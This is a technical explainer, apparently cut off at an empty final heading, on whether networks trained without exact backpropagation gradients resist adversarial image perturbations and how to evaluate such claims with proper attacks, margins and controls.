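# Do learning rules without exact backward gradients make neural networks robust to adversarial examples, and how can the claim be tested fairly?

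## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Neural networks that classify images learn by adjusting weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. Almost all of them learn by backpropagation (BP), which computes the exact derivative of the network's error with respect to every weight. An attacker can make a network trained this way label a horse as a dog by shifting each pixel of the photograph by an amount that people hardly notice. Since 2019 several papers have reported that other learning rules, most of them proposals for how brains might learn, produce networks that resist such tampering without special training against it. This would matter in practice if it held up, because the defence with the best record is slow to train and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

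### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Szegedy and colleagues described the weakness in 2013, and researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. An exact definition needs two conditions. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to class $c$ for an image $x$, and let $c^*$ be the correct class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, count a perturbation $\delta$ as a successful attack if

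$$\arg\max_{c'} \, p(c' \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The first condition requires the network's answer to be wrong. The second limits the size of the change, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget and the norm determines how the change is measured. Most of the relevant studies use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.03 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, many studies use 0.3. *Intrinsic Biologically Plausible Adversarial Robustness* (Tristany Farinha, Ortner and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.3 on CIFAR-10 as well, nearly ten times the usual budget. Because scores depend on the budget,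 its figures cannot be compared directly with figures for 8/255.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is stricter. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ it is

$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \,\big].$$

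An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly for every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can search all of these perturbations, so experimenters run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Some of those images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it.

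Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the architecture and all the weights, and can therefore differentiate the network. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, which may be a score for each class or just the winning label. An attacker without the weights can also train a substitute network and craft adversarial examples on it, which may also fool the target network. The definition above does not depend on how $\delta$ was found, so a network that is safe only while its weights stay secret is not robust in this sense.

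### FGSM and PGD

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and $\nabla_x L$ is its derivative with respect to the input pixels. Training uses the derivative with respect to the weights to adjust them and reduce the loss, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss.

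The sign function follows from the budget. A small change $\delta$ raises the loss by roughly $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L$. If no pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$, the loss rises most when every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. That rise is $\epsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute derivatives. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at a budget of 8/255 the loss can rise by about 96 times the average absolute derivative, even though no value moves by more than about 3 percent of its range. Many tiny changes add up, which partly explains why imperceptible perturbations suffice.

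FGSM is the best possible attack only if the loss is close to linear across the whole budget. Where the loss surface curves, one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard attack in 2017, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each of them. In the form given by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, it runs

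$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta^{t-1}), y)\big)\Big).$$

The set $\mathcal S$ contains all perturbations within the budget, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the starting point $\delta^0$ is a random member of $\mathcal S$. The projection cuts any pixel change larger than $\epsilon$ back to $\epsilon$. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 during training and 40 steps for most of their measurements. Both FGSM and PGD depend entirely on the gradient. If the gradient is wrong, or so small that rounding makes it zero, the attacks fail even when adversarial examples exist.

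### Adversarial training and its current scores

Adversarial training builds the attack into learning. In place of the ordinary loss the network minimises the worst loss that an attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. PGD approximates the inner maximum for each training image, and an ordinary weight update follows. By the count of Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each training iteration nine times as expensive. There is a price in clean accuracy too. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, matched 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models to ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture and found a mean loss of 7.6 percentage points on unperturbed images. A learning rule that gave robustness for nothing would save both costs.

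Robustness is usually compared on the public leaderboard described in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, which scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four white-box and black-box attacks. In an early edition of the leaderboard, an ordinary BP-trained network has a robust accuracy of 0.00 percent at 8/255, and the adversarially trained model of Madry and colleagues has 44.04 percent. Later gains came largely from scale and from synthetic training images. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) list 55.27 percent for adversarial training without synthetic data and reach 72.03 percent with 50 million generated images and an extra training signal from the image generator. The best entry in Bunzel's account of July 2026 is from Amini and colleagues, at 75.28 percent. Their method, *MeanSparse*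 (2024), suppresses small variations of an adversarially trained model's internal features around their means.

| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255, AutoAttack | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 | RobustBench |
| Adversarial training, Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 | RobustBench |
| Adversarial training, no synthetic images | 84.62 | 55.27 | Huang and colleagues |
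| Adversarial training, 50 million synthetic images, generator signal | 95.13 | 72.03 | Huang and colleagues |
| Adversarial training, 500 million training samples | 93.68 | 73.71 | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| MeanSparse on an adversarially trained model | 93.6 | 75.28 | Bunzel |

The mean over the 98 models that Bunzel lists is 53.44 percent. These are large networks, some with hundreds of millions of weights, whereas the PEPITA network of Tristany Farinha and colleagues has a single hidden layer of 1,024 units and classifies about half of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its natural comparison is a BP-trained network of the same size, but the table still helps in judging whether a robustness result is plausible. A network that kept 40 percent accuracy at 8/255 without training on adversarial examples would roughly match, with no extra computation, what the first successful adversarial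 training achieved on a much larger model. Such a result would be a reason to check the attack before trying to explain the robustness.

### Backpropagation and the rules that replace it

Consider a network in which layer $l$ computes $z_l = W_l h_{l-1}$ and passes on $h_l = \sigma(z_l)$, where $W_l$ is the matrix of weights and $\sigma$ a simple nonlinear function. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and computes an error signal $\delta_l$ for each earlier layer (the usual symbol, unrelated to the perturbation $\delta$):

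$$\delta_l = \big(W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}\big) \odot \sigma'(z_l).$$

The weights of layer $l$ change in proportion to $\delta_l h_{l-1}^{\top}$. The signal $\delta_l$ is the signal from the layer above, multiplied by the transpose of the forward weights and scaled by the local slope $\sigma'$.

Neuroscientists object to backpropagation's use of the transposed forward weights to carry errors backward. In a brain, the synapses that carry signals forward are physically separate from those that carry them back, and nobody knows a mechanism that would keep the two sets equal. This objection, called the weight transport problem, goes back to Grossberg and Crick in the late 1980s and is summarized in Akrout (2019), *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*.

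Several learning rules train networks without the exact gradient that backpropagation (BP) computes. Feedback alignment (FA) keeps the backward pass but sends the error through fixed random matrices. PEPITA replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass, on an input that the error has altered. Equilibrium propagation applies to networks that settle into a steady state, and compares the free state with one nudged towards the right answer. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together, and in its pure form uses no error signal. Target propagation gives each layer a desired activity, which it computes with learned approximate inverses of the layers above. The forward-forward algorithm trains each layer separately to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fabricated data. These rules differ a good deal in how far they stray from the exact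 gradient. For FA in two deep image networks, Akrout cites angles of more than 80 degrees between its weight updates and those of BP in most layers, where 90 degrees would mean no relation.

### Why anyone expects robustness from them

Adversarial examples that fool a network seem not to affect human viewers, and brains presumably do not run backpropagation. Tristany Farinha and colleagues therefore ask whether networks with more brain-like learning rules might be harder to attack.

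The premise that human vision is robust needs some qualification. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model got wrong, either under AutoAttack or without any attack. On average, the three did 25 percent worse on the attacked images than on the originals. Even with credit for every image the model got right, their mean accuracy was 90.46 percent. The study judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Three raters from one laboratory are a small sample. A more serious problem is that the attacker optimised these images against a network, not a person. No one can compute gradients through a human visual system, so people have only faced the equivalent of a transfer attack, while networks face white-box attacks. Even if human vision is robust, brains differ from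 these networks in architecture, data and much else besides the learning rule.

The other argument concerns the attack itself. By the chain rule, the input gradient that FGSM and PGD need is

$$\nabla_x L = W_1^{\top}\delta_1 ,$$

and $\delta_1$ is the very signal that BP uses to update the first layer. Tristany Farinha and colleagues point to this shared term and postulate that gradient attacks hit BP-trained networks harder. Akrout has a different mechanism in mind: the gradients that feedback alignment computes may be too inaccurate to design a successful attack with.

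Akrout's version depends on the attacker using the network's own training procedure. But a trained network is a fixed function, so its input gradient exists whatever rule set the weights. A white-box attacker can compute that gradient through the transposed forward weights, even if training never used the transpose. Tristany Farinha and colleagues accept this and let their attacker use the forward weights. The remaining hypothesis is that training with exact gradients leads to functions with more damaging input gradients than training with other rules. That could be true, but the shared term does not show it.

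### Three claims under one name

When a paper calls a network robust, it may mean only that the network withstood one particular attack, which can be a very weak result. Tristany Farinha and colleagues trained a BP network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples. The network would have seemed robust if they had tested it only with FGSM, under which it classified 45.06 percent of the test images correctly, but it classified only 0.05 percent correctly under PGD at the same perturbation budget.

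Some reported scores are too high to be true robust accuracies. Akrout reports that a feedback alignment network kept an accuracy of about 97 percent on MNIST under three gradient attacks, at every budget from 0 to 1. If pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, as is usual, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every test image into the same uniform grey. The network has to give that grey image a single label, which is correct for at most about 11 percent of the test images. Even without another attack, this shows that the true robust accuracy at budgets of 0.5 and above is far below 97 percent, and that the three attacks missed adversarial images that exist.

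A paper may also mean that the network is harder to attack, perhaps because the gradient is noisy or the attacker needs many more steps or queries. This helps somewhat against an attacker with little time, but the protection tends not to last. According to Huang and colleagues, RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness or on optimisation loops during classification, because attacks tailored to such defences frequently break them and evaluating them properly is demanding. This probably rules out some of the networks at issue here, since a network trained by equilibrium propagation normally has to settle iteratively before it gives an answer.

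The strongest claim is that, for a given share of test images, no adversarial example exists within the budget. Only this property of the function the network computes is intrinsic robustness, and a test of a learning rule has to establish it. Tristany Farinha and colleagues use the term differently, calling robustness intrinsic whenever the network has trained only on natural images. That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a network that meets it may appear robust only because the attack was too weak to find adversarial examples that exist.

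Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, so comparing two networks by it can mislead. Suppose an attack reduces a BP-trained network to 10 percent accuracy and a feedback alignment network of the same size to 40 percent. Their true robust accuracies are then at most 10 and 40 percent, so both could be zero, or the BP network could even be the more robust of the two. Testing whether the gap is real requires stronger attacks on the feedback alignment network, because a stronger attack on the BP network could only widen the apparent gap.

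## What a learning rule can change about a network's robustness

A learning rule can affect robust accuracy only through the weights it produces, because a trained network is a fixed function that an attacker with the weights can differentiate. If a rule makes networks more robust, its weights must have some property that weights trained with backpropagation lack. For small perturbations, a short calculation shows what that property must be.

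### The first-order radius

Let $z_c(x)$ be the network's score for class $c$, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The margin of an image $x$ with label $y$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} z_c(x).$$

The margin is positive when the network is right and reaches zero where its decision flips. The linear estimate behind FGSM applies to the margin as well as to the loss, so the worst perturbation within the budget leaves

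$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} m(x+\delta) \;\approx\; m(x) - \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1 ,$$

and the right-hand side reaches zero at the first-order radius

$$r(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1}.$$

Take a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, a margin of 5 and an average absolute derivative of 0.05. The sum of the absolute derivatives is about 154 and the radius is 0.033, just above the usual budget of 8/255. To double that radius, a learning rule would have to double the margin at the same gradient, halve the gradient at the same margin, or do some of each. (With many classes the runner-up is not always the easiest target, so a careful measurement computes the ratio for every wrong class and takes the smallest.)

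Neither half of the ratio means anything alone. Multiply the weights and biases of the last layer by ten. Every score grows tenfold, and so do the margin and its gradient, which leaves the ratio as it was:

$$\frac{10\,m(x)}{\|10\,\nabla_x m(x)\|_1} = r(x).$$

The true robustness also stays the same, because the order of the scores does not change for any image. The biases must grow with the weights, or their share in each score would shrink and the network would compute a different function. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, note the same invariance when all the weights of certain networks grow by a common factor.

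A learning rule can shrink a network's input gradients by leaving small weights in the last layer, or enlarge its margins by leaving large ones, without making the network harder to fool. A study that reports smaller gradients as evidence of robustness should therefore report them relative to the margin. Large scores can also saturate the output probabilities, which stalls an attack that follows the gradient of the loss.

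The radius is exact for a linear classifier, but for a deep network it is an estimate, and sometimes a bad one, because the gradient can change within the perturbation budget.

### Fragile features in the data

The main reason to doubt that any ordinary learning rule will help comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has done the worst:

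$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

On this account, many features in ordinary photographs predict the class well, but people do not notice them and a tiny perturbation reverses them. The ordinary training loss rewards accurate prediction whether it relies on fragile features or sturdy ones, so a network that learns to be accurate will use both.

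Their main experiment tests whether a network can learn anything from fragile features alone. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to some other class $t$, then labelled the image $t$. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a dog called a cat. When $t$ was chosen at random, a new network trained on this set correctly classified 63.3 percent of the original, correctly labelled test images, against 95.3 percent after training on the original data. The perturbation can also shift the sturdy features slightly towards $t$, so they may have contributed to this result. In a stricter version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the sturdy features pointed to the wrong answer, and the network still reached 43.7 percent. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, accuracy was 87.9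 percent with random labels and 64.4 percent in the stricter version.

Fragile features would also explain why an image made to fool one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a relabelled set made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. Architectures that learned better from this set were also more vulnerable, when trained ordinarily, to adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50.

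If the weakness comes from the data, a network trained with a different learning rule should have it too as soon as it becomes accurate. Ilyas and colleagues say that vulnerability does not stem from a specific training method. They rebuilt the training images to contain only the features an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on those images gave considerable robustness. This shows that ordinary training does not always produce fragile networks. But they did not test rules such as feedback alignment or Hebbian learning, so their result does not show that these rules would pick up the same fragile features from ordinary photographs.

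The learning rule could still affect robustness for two further reasons. First, the study describes artificial data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but training with standard losses produces an accurate and fragile one. Second, the study notes that fragile features need not be the only cause, since Nakkiran has constructed adversarial examples that do not use them. A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), attributes adversarial examples to superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has units. A learning rule could conceivably change how tightly a network packs its features.

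The prediction also depends on accuracy. If a rule trains a network poorly, the network may fail to learn the fragile features as well as the others, which would make it both hard to attack and inaccurate.

### What gradient training misses

Many sets of weights usually fit the same training data, and the learning algorithm determines which one the network ends up with. Theorists call an algorithm's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others its implicit bias. If gradient training is biased towards fragile solutions, another rule might produce a more robust network with the same data and architecture.

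Vardi and colleagues prove that such a bias exists in a restricted setting. Their networks have two layers and use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the exponential or the logistic loss. Earlier work had shown that if such training classifies every training point correctly, the direction of the weight vector $\theta$ converges to a solution of the first-order (KKT) conditions for

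$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training point } i ,$$

where $N_\theta(x)$ is the network's single output. Training thus tends towards small weights that still separate the classes by a set margin. In a linear classifier this also gives the greatest distance to the decision boundary, and one might expect it to make networks robust as well.

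A small example in the paper shows why it need not. Let the inputs have $d$ dimensions, and let training point $i$ be zero everywhere except for the value $\sqrt d$ in position $i$. Half the points belong to each class, and each point has its own hidden unit. One network gives every unit a bias of $-1$, so a unit stays off unless the input is well on the way to that unit's training point. Flipping a label then takes a perturbation of Euclidean length $\sqrt d/2$. Another network halves the hidden weights and sets the biases to zero. It fits the data equally well with smaller weights, so the minimisation ranks it higher. But every training point is exactly at the threshold of all the other units, so an attacker can switch on all the units of the opposite class at once. A perturbation of length $2\sqrt 2$ turns the output from 1 to $-1$, whatever the dimension. At $d = 784$, the number of pixels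 in an MNIST digit, the two lengths are 14 and about 2.8.

The first-order radius can rank the same two networks in the wrong order. Software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at its threshold to be zero, so at a training point only the one active unit contributes to the computed gradient. The Euclidean radius is then $\sqrt d/2$ for the robust network and $\sqrt d$ for the fragile one. Anyone who uses the radius to compare learning rules has to check it with an attack that recomputes the gradient as it changes the input.

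The general result covers $m$ training points of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly at right angles to each other. Some network exists whose prediction on any training point can be flipped only by a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt d$. But if neither class is rare, a perturbation of length at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$ is enough to flip the predictions of every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width or starting weights. The same perturbation direction, $\sum_i y_i x_i$, works for all the training points, up to sign.

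These assumptions are far from practice. Even if the points are exactly orthogonal, the theorem allows at most $(d+1)/3$ of them, or 261 at the size of an MNIST image, whereas MNIST has 60,000 training digits, many of them much alike. The theorem covers Euclidean perturbations of training points, but not test images or deeper networks. In experiments on random data with up to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues found that the attack still worked with up to $d^{1.5}$ training points, which is more than 31,000 at the largest size. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

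For other learning rules the theorem leaves the matter open, as the paper itself acknowledges. The proof uses the fact that at a KKT point the weights of hidden unit $j$ have the form

$$w_j = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, v_j\, \sigma'_{ij}\, x_i ,$$

with non-negative multipliers $\lambda_i$. The unit's output weight $v_j$ appears in it because the exact gradient travels back through that weight. Feedback alignment would put a fixed random number in its place, so its networks need not end at a KKT point, and the theorem neither condemns them nor clears them. A rule that did end at one would inherit the weakness however it got there.

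*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) studies data in $K$ clusters whose centres have length one and are at right angles to each other. Each of the two classes contains several clusters. A network can separate the classes by learning one average direction for each class or by learning every cluster centre. Both solutions are accurate on clean data, but the second is much more robust. With average directions, the output at a cluster centre is 1, and the gradient has length $\sqrt K$ once an attack activates the units for both classes. A Euclidean perturbation slightly longer than $1/\sqrt K$ can therefore cause a misclassification. A network that learns the centres withstands perturbations up to nearly $\sqrt2/2$, half the distance between two centres. For ten clusters, the two limits are 0.32 and 0.71.

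According to Min and Vidal, Frei and colleagues proved in 2023 that gradient flow always leads ReLU networks to a fragile solution on nearly the same data, although a robust ReLU network exists. Min and Vidal kept gradient flow but changed the activation function. Each unit raises its ReLU output to a power $p$ and divides the result by a power of the length of its weight vector, which weakens its response to inputs at a wide angle to that vector. With $p = 3$, training found the individual centres.

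The proofs about attack radii apply to classifiers that Min and Vidal constructed by hand. They conjecture that training from very small starting weights reaches those classifiers, and they support this with an analysis of early training on simplified data and with simulations on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. They also trained networks to distinguish odd from even MNIST digits, and robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks rose with $p$ while clean accuracy rose slightly. So a change of activation function alone can produce the kind of difference that papers attribute to a learning rule.

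The setting studied by Frei and colleagues is the clearest case where a different learning rule could improve robustness, because robust weights exist for the same architecture but gradient flow does not find them. Competitive Hebbian learning, which moves the weights of the most strongly responding unit towards the current input, tends to find cluster centres and does not use class labels. It might well find the robust solution on these data, but this is a guess based on how the rule works, and neither Min and Vidal nor Vardi and colleagues test it. Success on such data would not settle the question for CIFAR-10, because photographs do not fall into a few well-separated clusters in pixel space.

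### Evolution strategies and noise in the weights

Some training methods never compute a derivative at all. Zeroth-order methods use only the value of the loss at different settings of the weights, and evolution strategies are the best-known family. In the common Gaussian form, each update draws many random vectors $v_i$, adds each to the current weights $\theta$ at a noise scale $\sigma$, measures the loss of every altered network, and moves the weights away from alterations that did badly and towards those that did well. As Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, set out for a reward to be maximised, this follows the gradient of an average. Written for a loss, the average and its gradient are

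$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mathcal N(0,I)}\big[L(\theta + \sigma v)\big], \qquad \nabla_\theta L_\sigma(\theta) = \frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[v\, L(\theta+\sigma v)\big].$$

The method thus minimises the mean loss of a cloud of networks around $\theta$. For a smooth loss and small $\sigma$, the average is close to

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2_\theta L(\theta),$$

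which adds a penalty on the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, show that the standard estimator, which compares the loss at two points per update, favours solutions with a small trace of this kind. They prove convergence to approximately flat minima for convex and sufficiently smooth losses, a class that leaves out most neural networks.

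The choice of learning rule can change which weights a network ends up with. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows this most clearly on a two-dimensional landscape with a ring of high reward around a hole of zero reward. With a noise scale of 0.16, the evolution strategy placed its centre in the hole, because most of the randomly perturbed points around that centre then lay on the ring. With a scale of 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as ordinary gradient ascent does. The paper also compares controllers with about 167,000 weights, trained to make a simulated humanoid walk by an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm or TRPO, a gradient-based method, with ten independently trained controllers for each. When random noise was added to the trained weights, the controllers from the evolution strategy kept significantly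 more of their reward than those from either of the other methods.

The difference depends on the noise scale. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the update converges to the ordinary gradient in high dimensions if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is now the number of weights. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues for a similar conclusion. The humanoid experiment used $\sigma = 0.02$, about eight times $1/\sqrt d$ for its network. The theorem describes a limit, so it sets no threshold for a given network, but the comparison is consistent with the visible effect of the noise. An evolution strategy with very small noise is in effect a slow, noisy version of BP, so there is no reason to expect it to produce a different kind of network.

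Lehman and colleagues tested only noise in the weights, and they speculate about how it relates to other kinds of noise. There are good reasons to expect that robustness to weight noise carries over little to adversarial inputs. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, all equal to 0.5, and weights of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ that give a margin of 0.5. Random weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the weights themselves, changes the output by a standard deviation of about 0.28, because the individual changes mostly cancel. It flips the decision roughly 4 times in 100. An attacker who changes the input can make every pixel's change push the output the same way. The absolute weights sum to about 31, so moving each pixel by about 0.016, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, is enough to flip the decision.

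Scale invariance leads to the same conclusion. Multiplying this classifier's weights by ten lets it tolerate ten times as much weight noise, but an attacker still needs an input perturbation of exactly 0.016. Training against weight noise of a fixed size can therefore lower the loss just by enlarging the weights, without changing robustness to input perturbations.

However, noise $E$ in the first layer's weights shifts that layer's activity by $Ex$, and an input perturbation $\delta$ shifts it by $W_1\delta$. Training under weight noise should therefore make the later layers less sensitive to both kinds of shift. But the input gradient is $W_1^\top \delta_1$, where $\delta_1$ is the error signal at the first layer, so large weights in $W_1$ can offset a reduction in $\delta_1$, and which effect is larger has to be measured.

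A search of preprints from 2024 to 2026 found no study that attacks the inputs of a network trained by an evolution strategy or another zeroth-order method. Some papers use similar terms but address other questions. In *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026), robustness means tolerance to a badly chosen learning rate, and *NERO-Net* (2026) uses evolution to design the architecture of convolutional networks. The computation that zeroth-order methods require probably explains part of the gap. *Hierarchical Zero-Order Optimization for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as largely confined to fine-tuning and generally impractical for training deep networks from scratch. That judgement may be becoming outdated, since Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576 altered copies per update. A small MNIST network would need far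 less computation.

### Predictions that separate the views

The simplest test compares a network trained with backpropagation (BP) to one trained by another rule. Both have the same architecture and clean accuracy, and each is attacked using its exact input gradient. If fragile features in the data determine robustness, the gap in robustness should close as the clean accuracies converge. If the other rule leads to a more robust solution, the gap should persist, and that rule's network should have a larger median ratio of margin to gradient. A gap that appears only when the attacker uses the network's own inexact training signal would support neither explanation, because it reflects the attack rather than the network's robustness.

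A finer test is to craft adversarial perturbations on one BP network and try them on both a second BP network with different starting weights and the network trained by the other rule. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the perturbations should fool both targets about equally often, provided the targets are about equally accurate. If they fool the second BP network far more often, the two rules have probably led their networks to learn different features. This would not show that the other network is robust, because it may have fragile features of its own.

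The relabelled training set can address this more directly, and it seems usable with other learning rules. Researchers would perturb CIFAR-10 images with a BP network, relabel each class consistently as some other class, and train a network on the result with the rule in question. A network that relies on robust features will learn the wrong labels and score well below the 10 percent expected from random guessing on the original test set. If it scores well above 10 percent, it has learned the same fragile features as the BP network. Ilyas and colleagues got 43.7 percent with a much larger model, so a BP network of the same size has to go through the same procedure for comparison.

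An experiment based on the theorem of Vardi and colleagues would run on a laptop. One could train two-layer ReLU networks on a few hundred random points in 1,000 dimensions, once with BP and once with feedback alignment, until both fit every point, and then measure how far each training point must move along $\sum_i y_i x_i$ before its predicted label flips. If equally short perturbations flip the feedback alignment network's predictions, the bias toward non-robust solutions is not limited to exact gradients. If they do not, the next step is to search for short perturbations in other directions, since the theorem's direction is specific to the solutions that gradient flow reaches.

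For evolution strategies, the natural test is to vary the noise scale $\sigma$. If tolerance to weight noise carries over to input perturbations, robust accuracy should rise with $\sigma$ among networks of equal clean accuracy, and fall to the level of backpropagation as $\sigma$ approaches zero. Measuring the overall size of the weights at each $\sigma$ would show whether training has merely enlarged them.

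## Attacking with the network's true gradient

FGSM and PGD follow the derivative of the loss with respect to the image. For a network trained by feedback alignment, standard software gives these attacks a different vector unless the experimenter prevents it. Several well-known robustness results for this family of rules come from attacks that used the wrong vector, or very probably did. The gradient is therefore the first thing to check, because an incorrect one can account for the whole reported effect and the mistake takes only minutes to find.

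### Feedback alignment and its variants

Feedback alignment (FA) changes one factor in the error signal of backpropagation (BP), the transposed forward weights $W_{l+1}^{\top}$:

$$\delta_l = \big(B_{l+1}\,\delta_{l+1}\big)\odot\sigma'(z_l).$$

The matrix $B_{l+1}$ has the same shape as $W_{l+1}^{\top}$, but its entries are random and stay fixed throughout training. The weights of layer $l$ still change in proportion to $\delta_l h_{l-1}^{\top}$. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) explains that networks can learn this way because the forward weights adapt until the pseudo-gradient points in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. Researchers usually measure this agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026) calls the standard metric for this family of learning rules.

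Direct feedback alignment (DFA), which Nøkland proposed in 2016, does not pass the error from layer to layer at all. It sends the output error $\delta_N$ straight to every hidden layer:

$$\delta_l = \big(B_l\,\delta_N\big)\odot\sigma'(z_l).$$

Here $B_l$ has one row for each unit of layer $l$ and one column for each output. The rule is attractive in practice because all layers can update in parallel, but Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* that it fails on deep convolutional networks.

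The sign-symmetry rules of Liao, Leibo and Poggio lie between FA and BP. They keep the layer-by-layer recursion of FA but give each feedback weight the sign of the matching forward weight. The three variants differ in the magnitudes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{uSF:}\quad & B_l = \mathrm{sign}(W_l^{\top}) \\
\text{frSF:}\quad & B_l = |R_l| \odot \mathrm{sign}(W_l^{\top}), \quad R_l \text{ random and fixed} \\
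\text{brSF:}\quad & B_l = |R_l| \odot \mathrm{sign}(W_l^{\top}), \quad R_l \text{ redrawn after every update}
\end{aligned}
$$

The abbreviations stand for uniform, fixed random-magnitude and batchwise random-magnitude sign-concordant feedback. In practice, uSF needs a scaling factor to keep the signals from growing or shrinking from layer to layer. *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, 2021) uses the standard deviation of the initial weights as this factor.

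Accuracy on hard tasks depends heavily on how close the feedback weights are to the transposed forward weights. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, plain FA reaches about a quarter of BP's accuracy on ImageNet. Two methods that adjust the feedback weights during training, Weight Mirror and Kolen–Pollack learning, come within about one percentage point of BP. If an inexact gradient causes the apparent robustness of FA networks, that robustness should shrink as the feedback weights get closer to the transposed forward weights, and rules that nearly match BP should show almost none.

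### How the software passes on the wrong gradient

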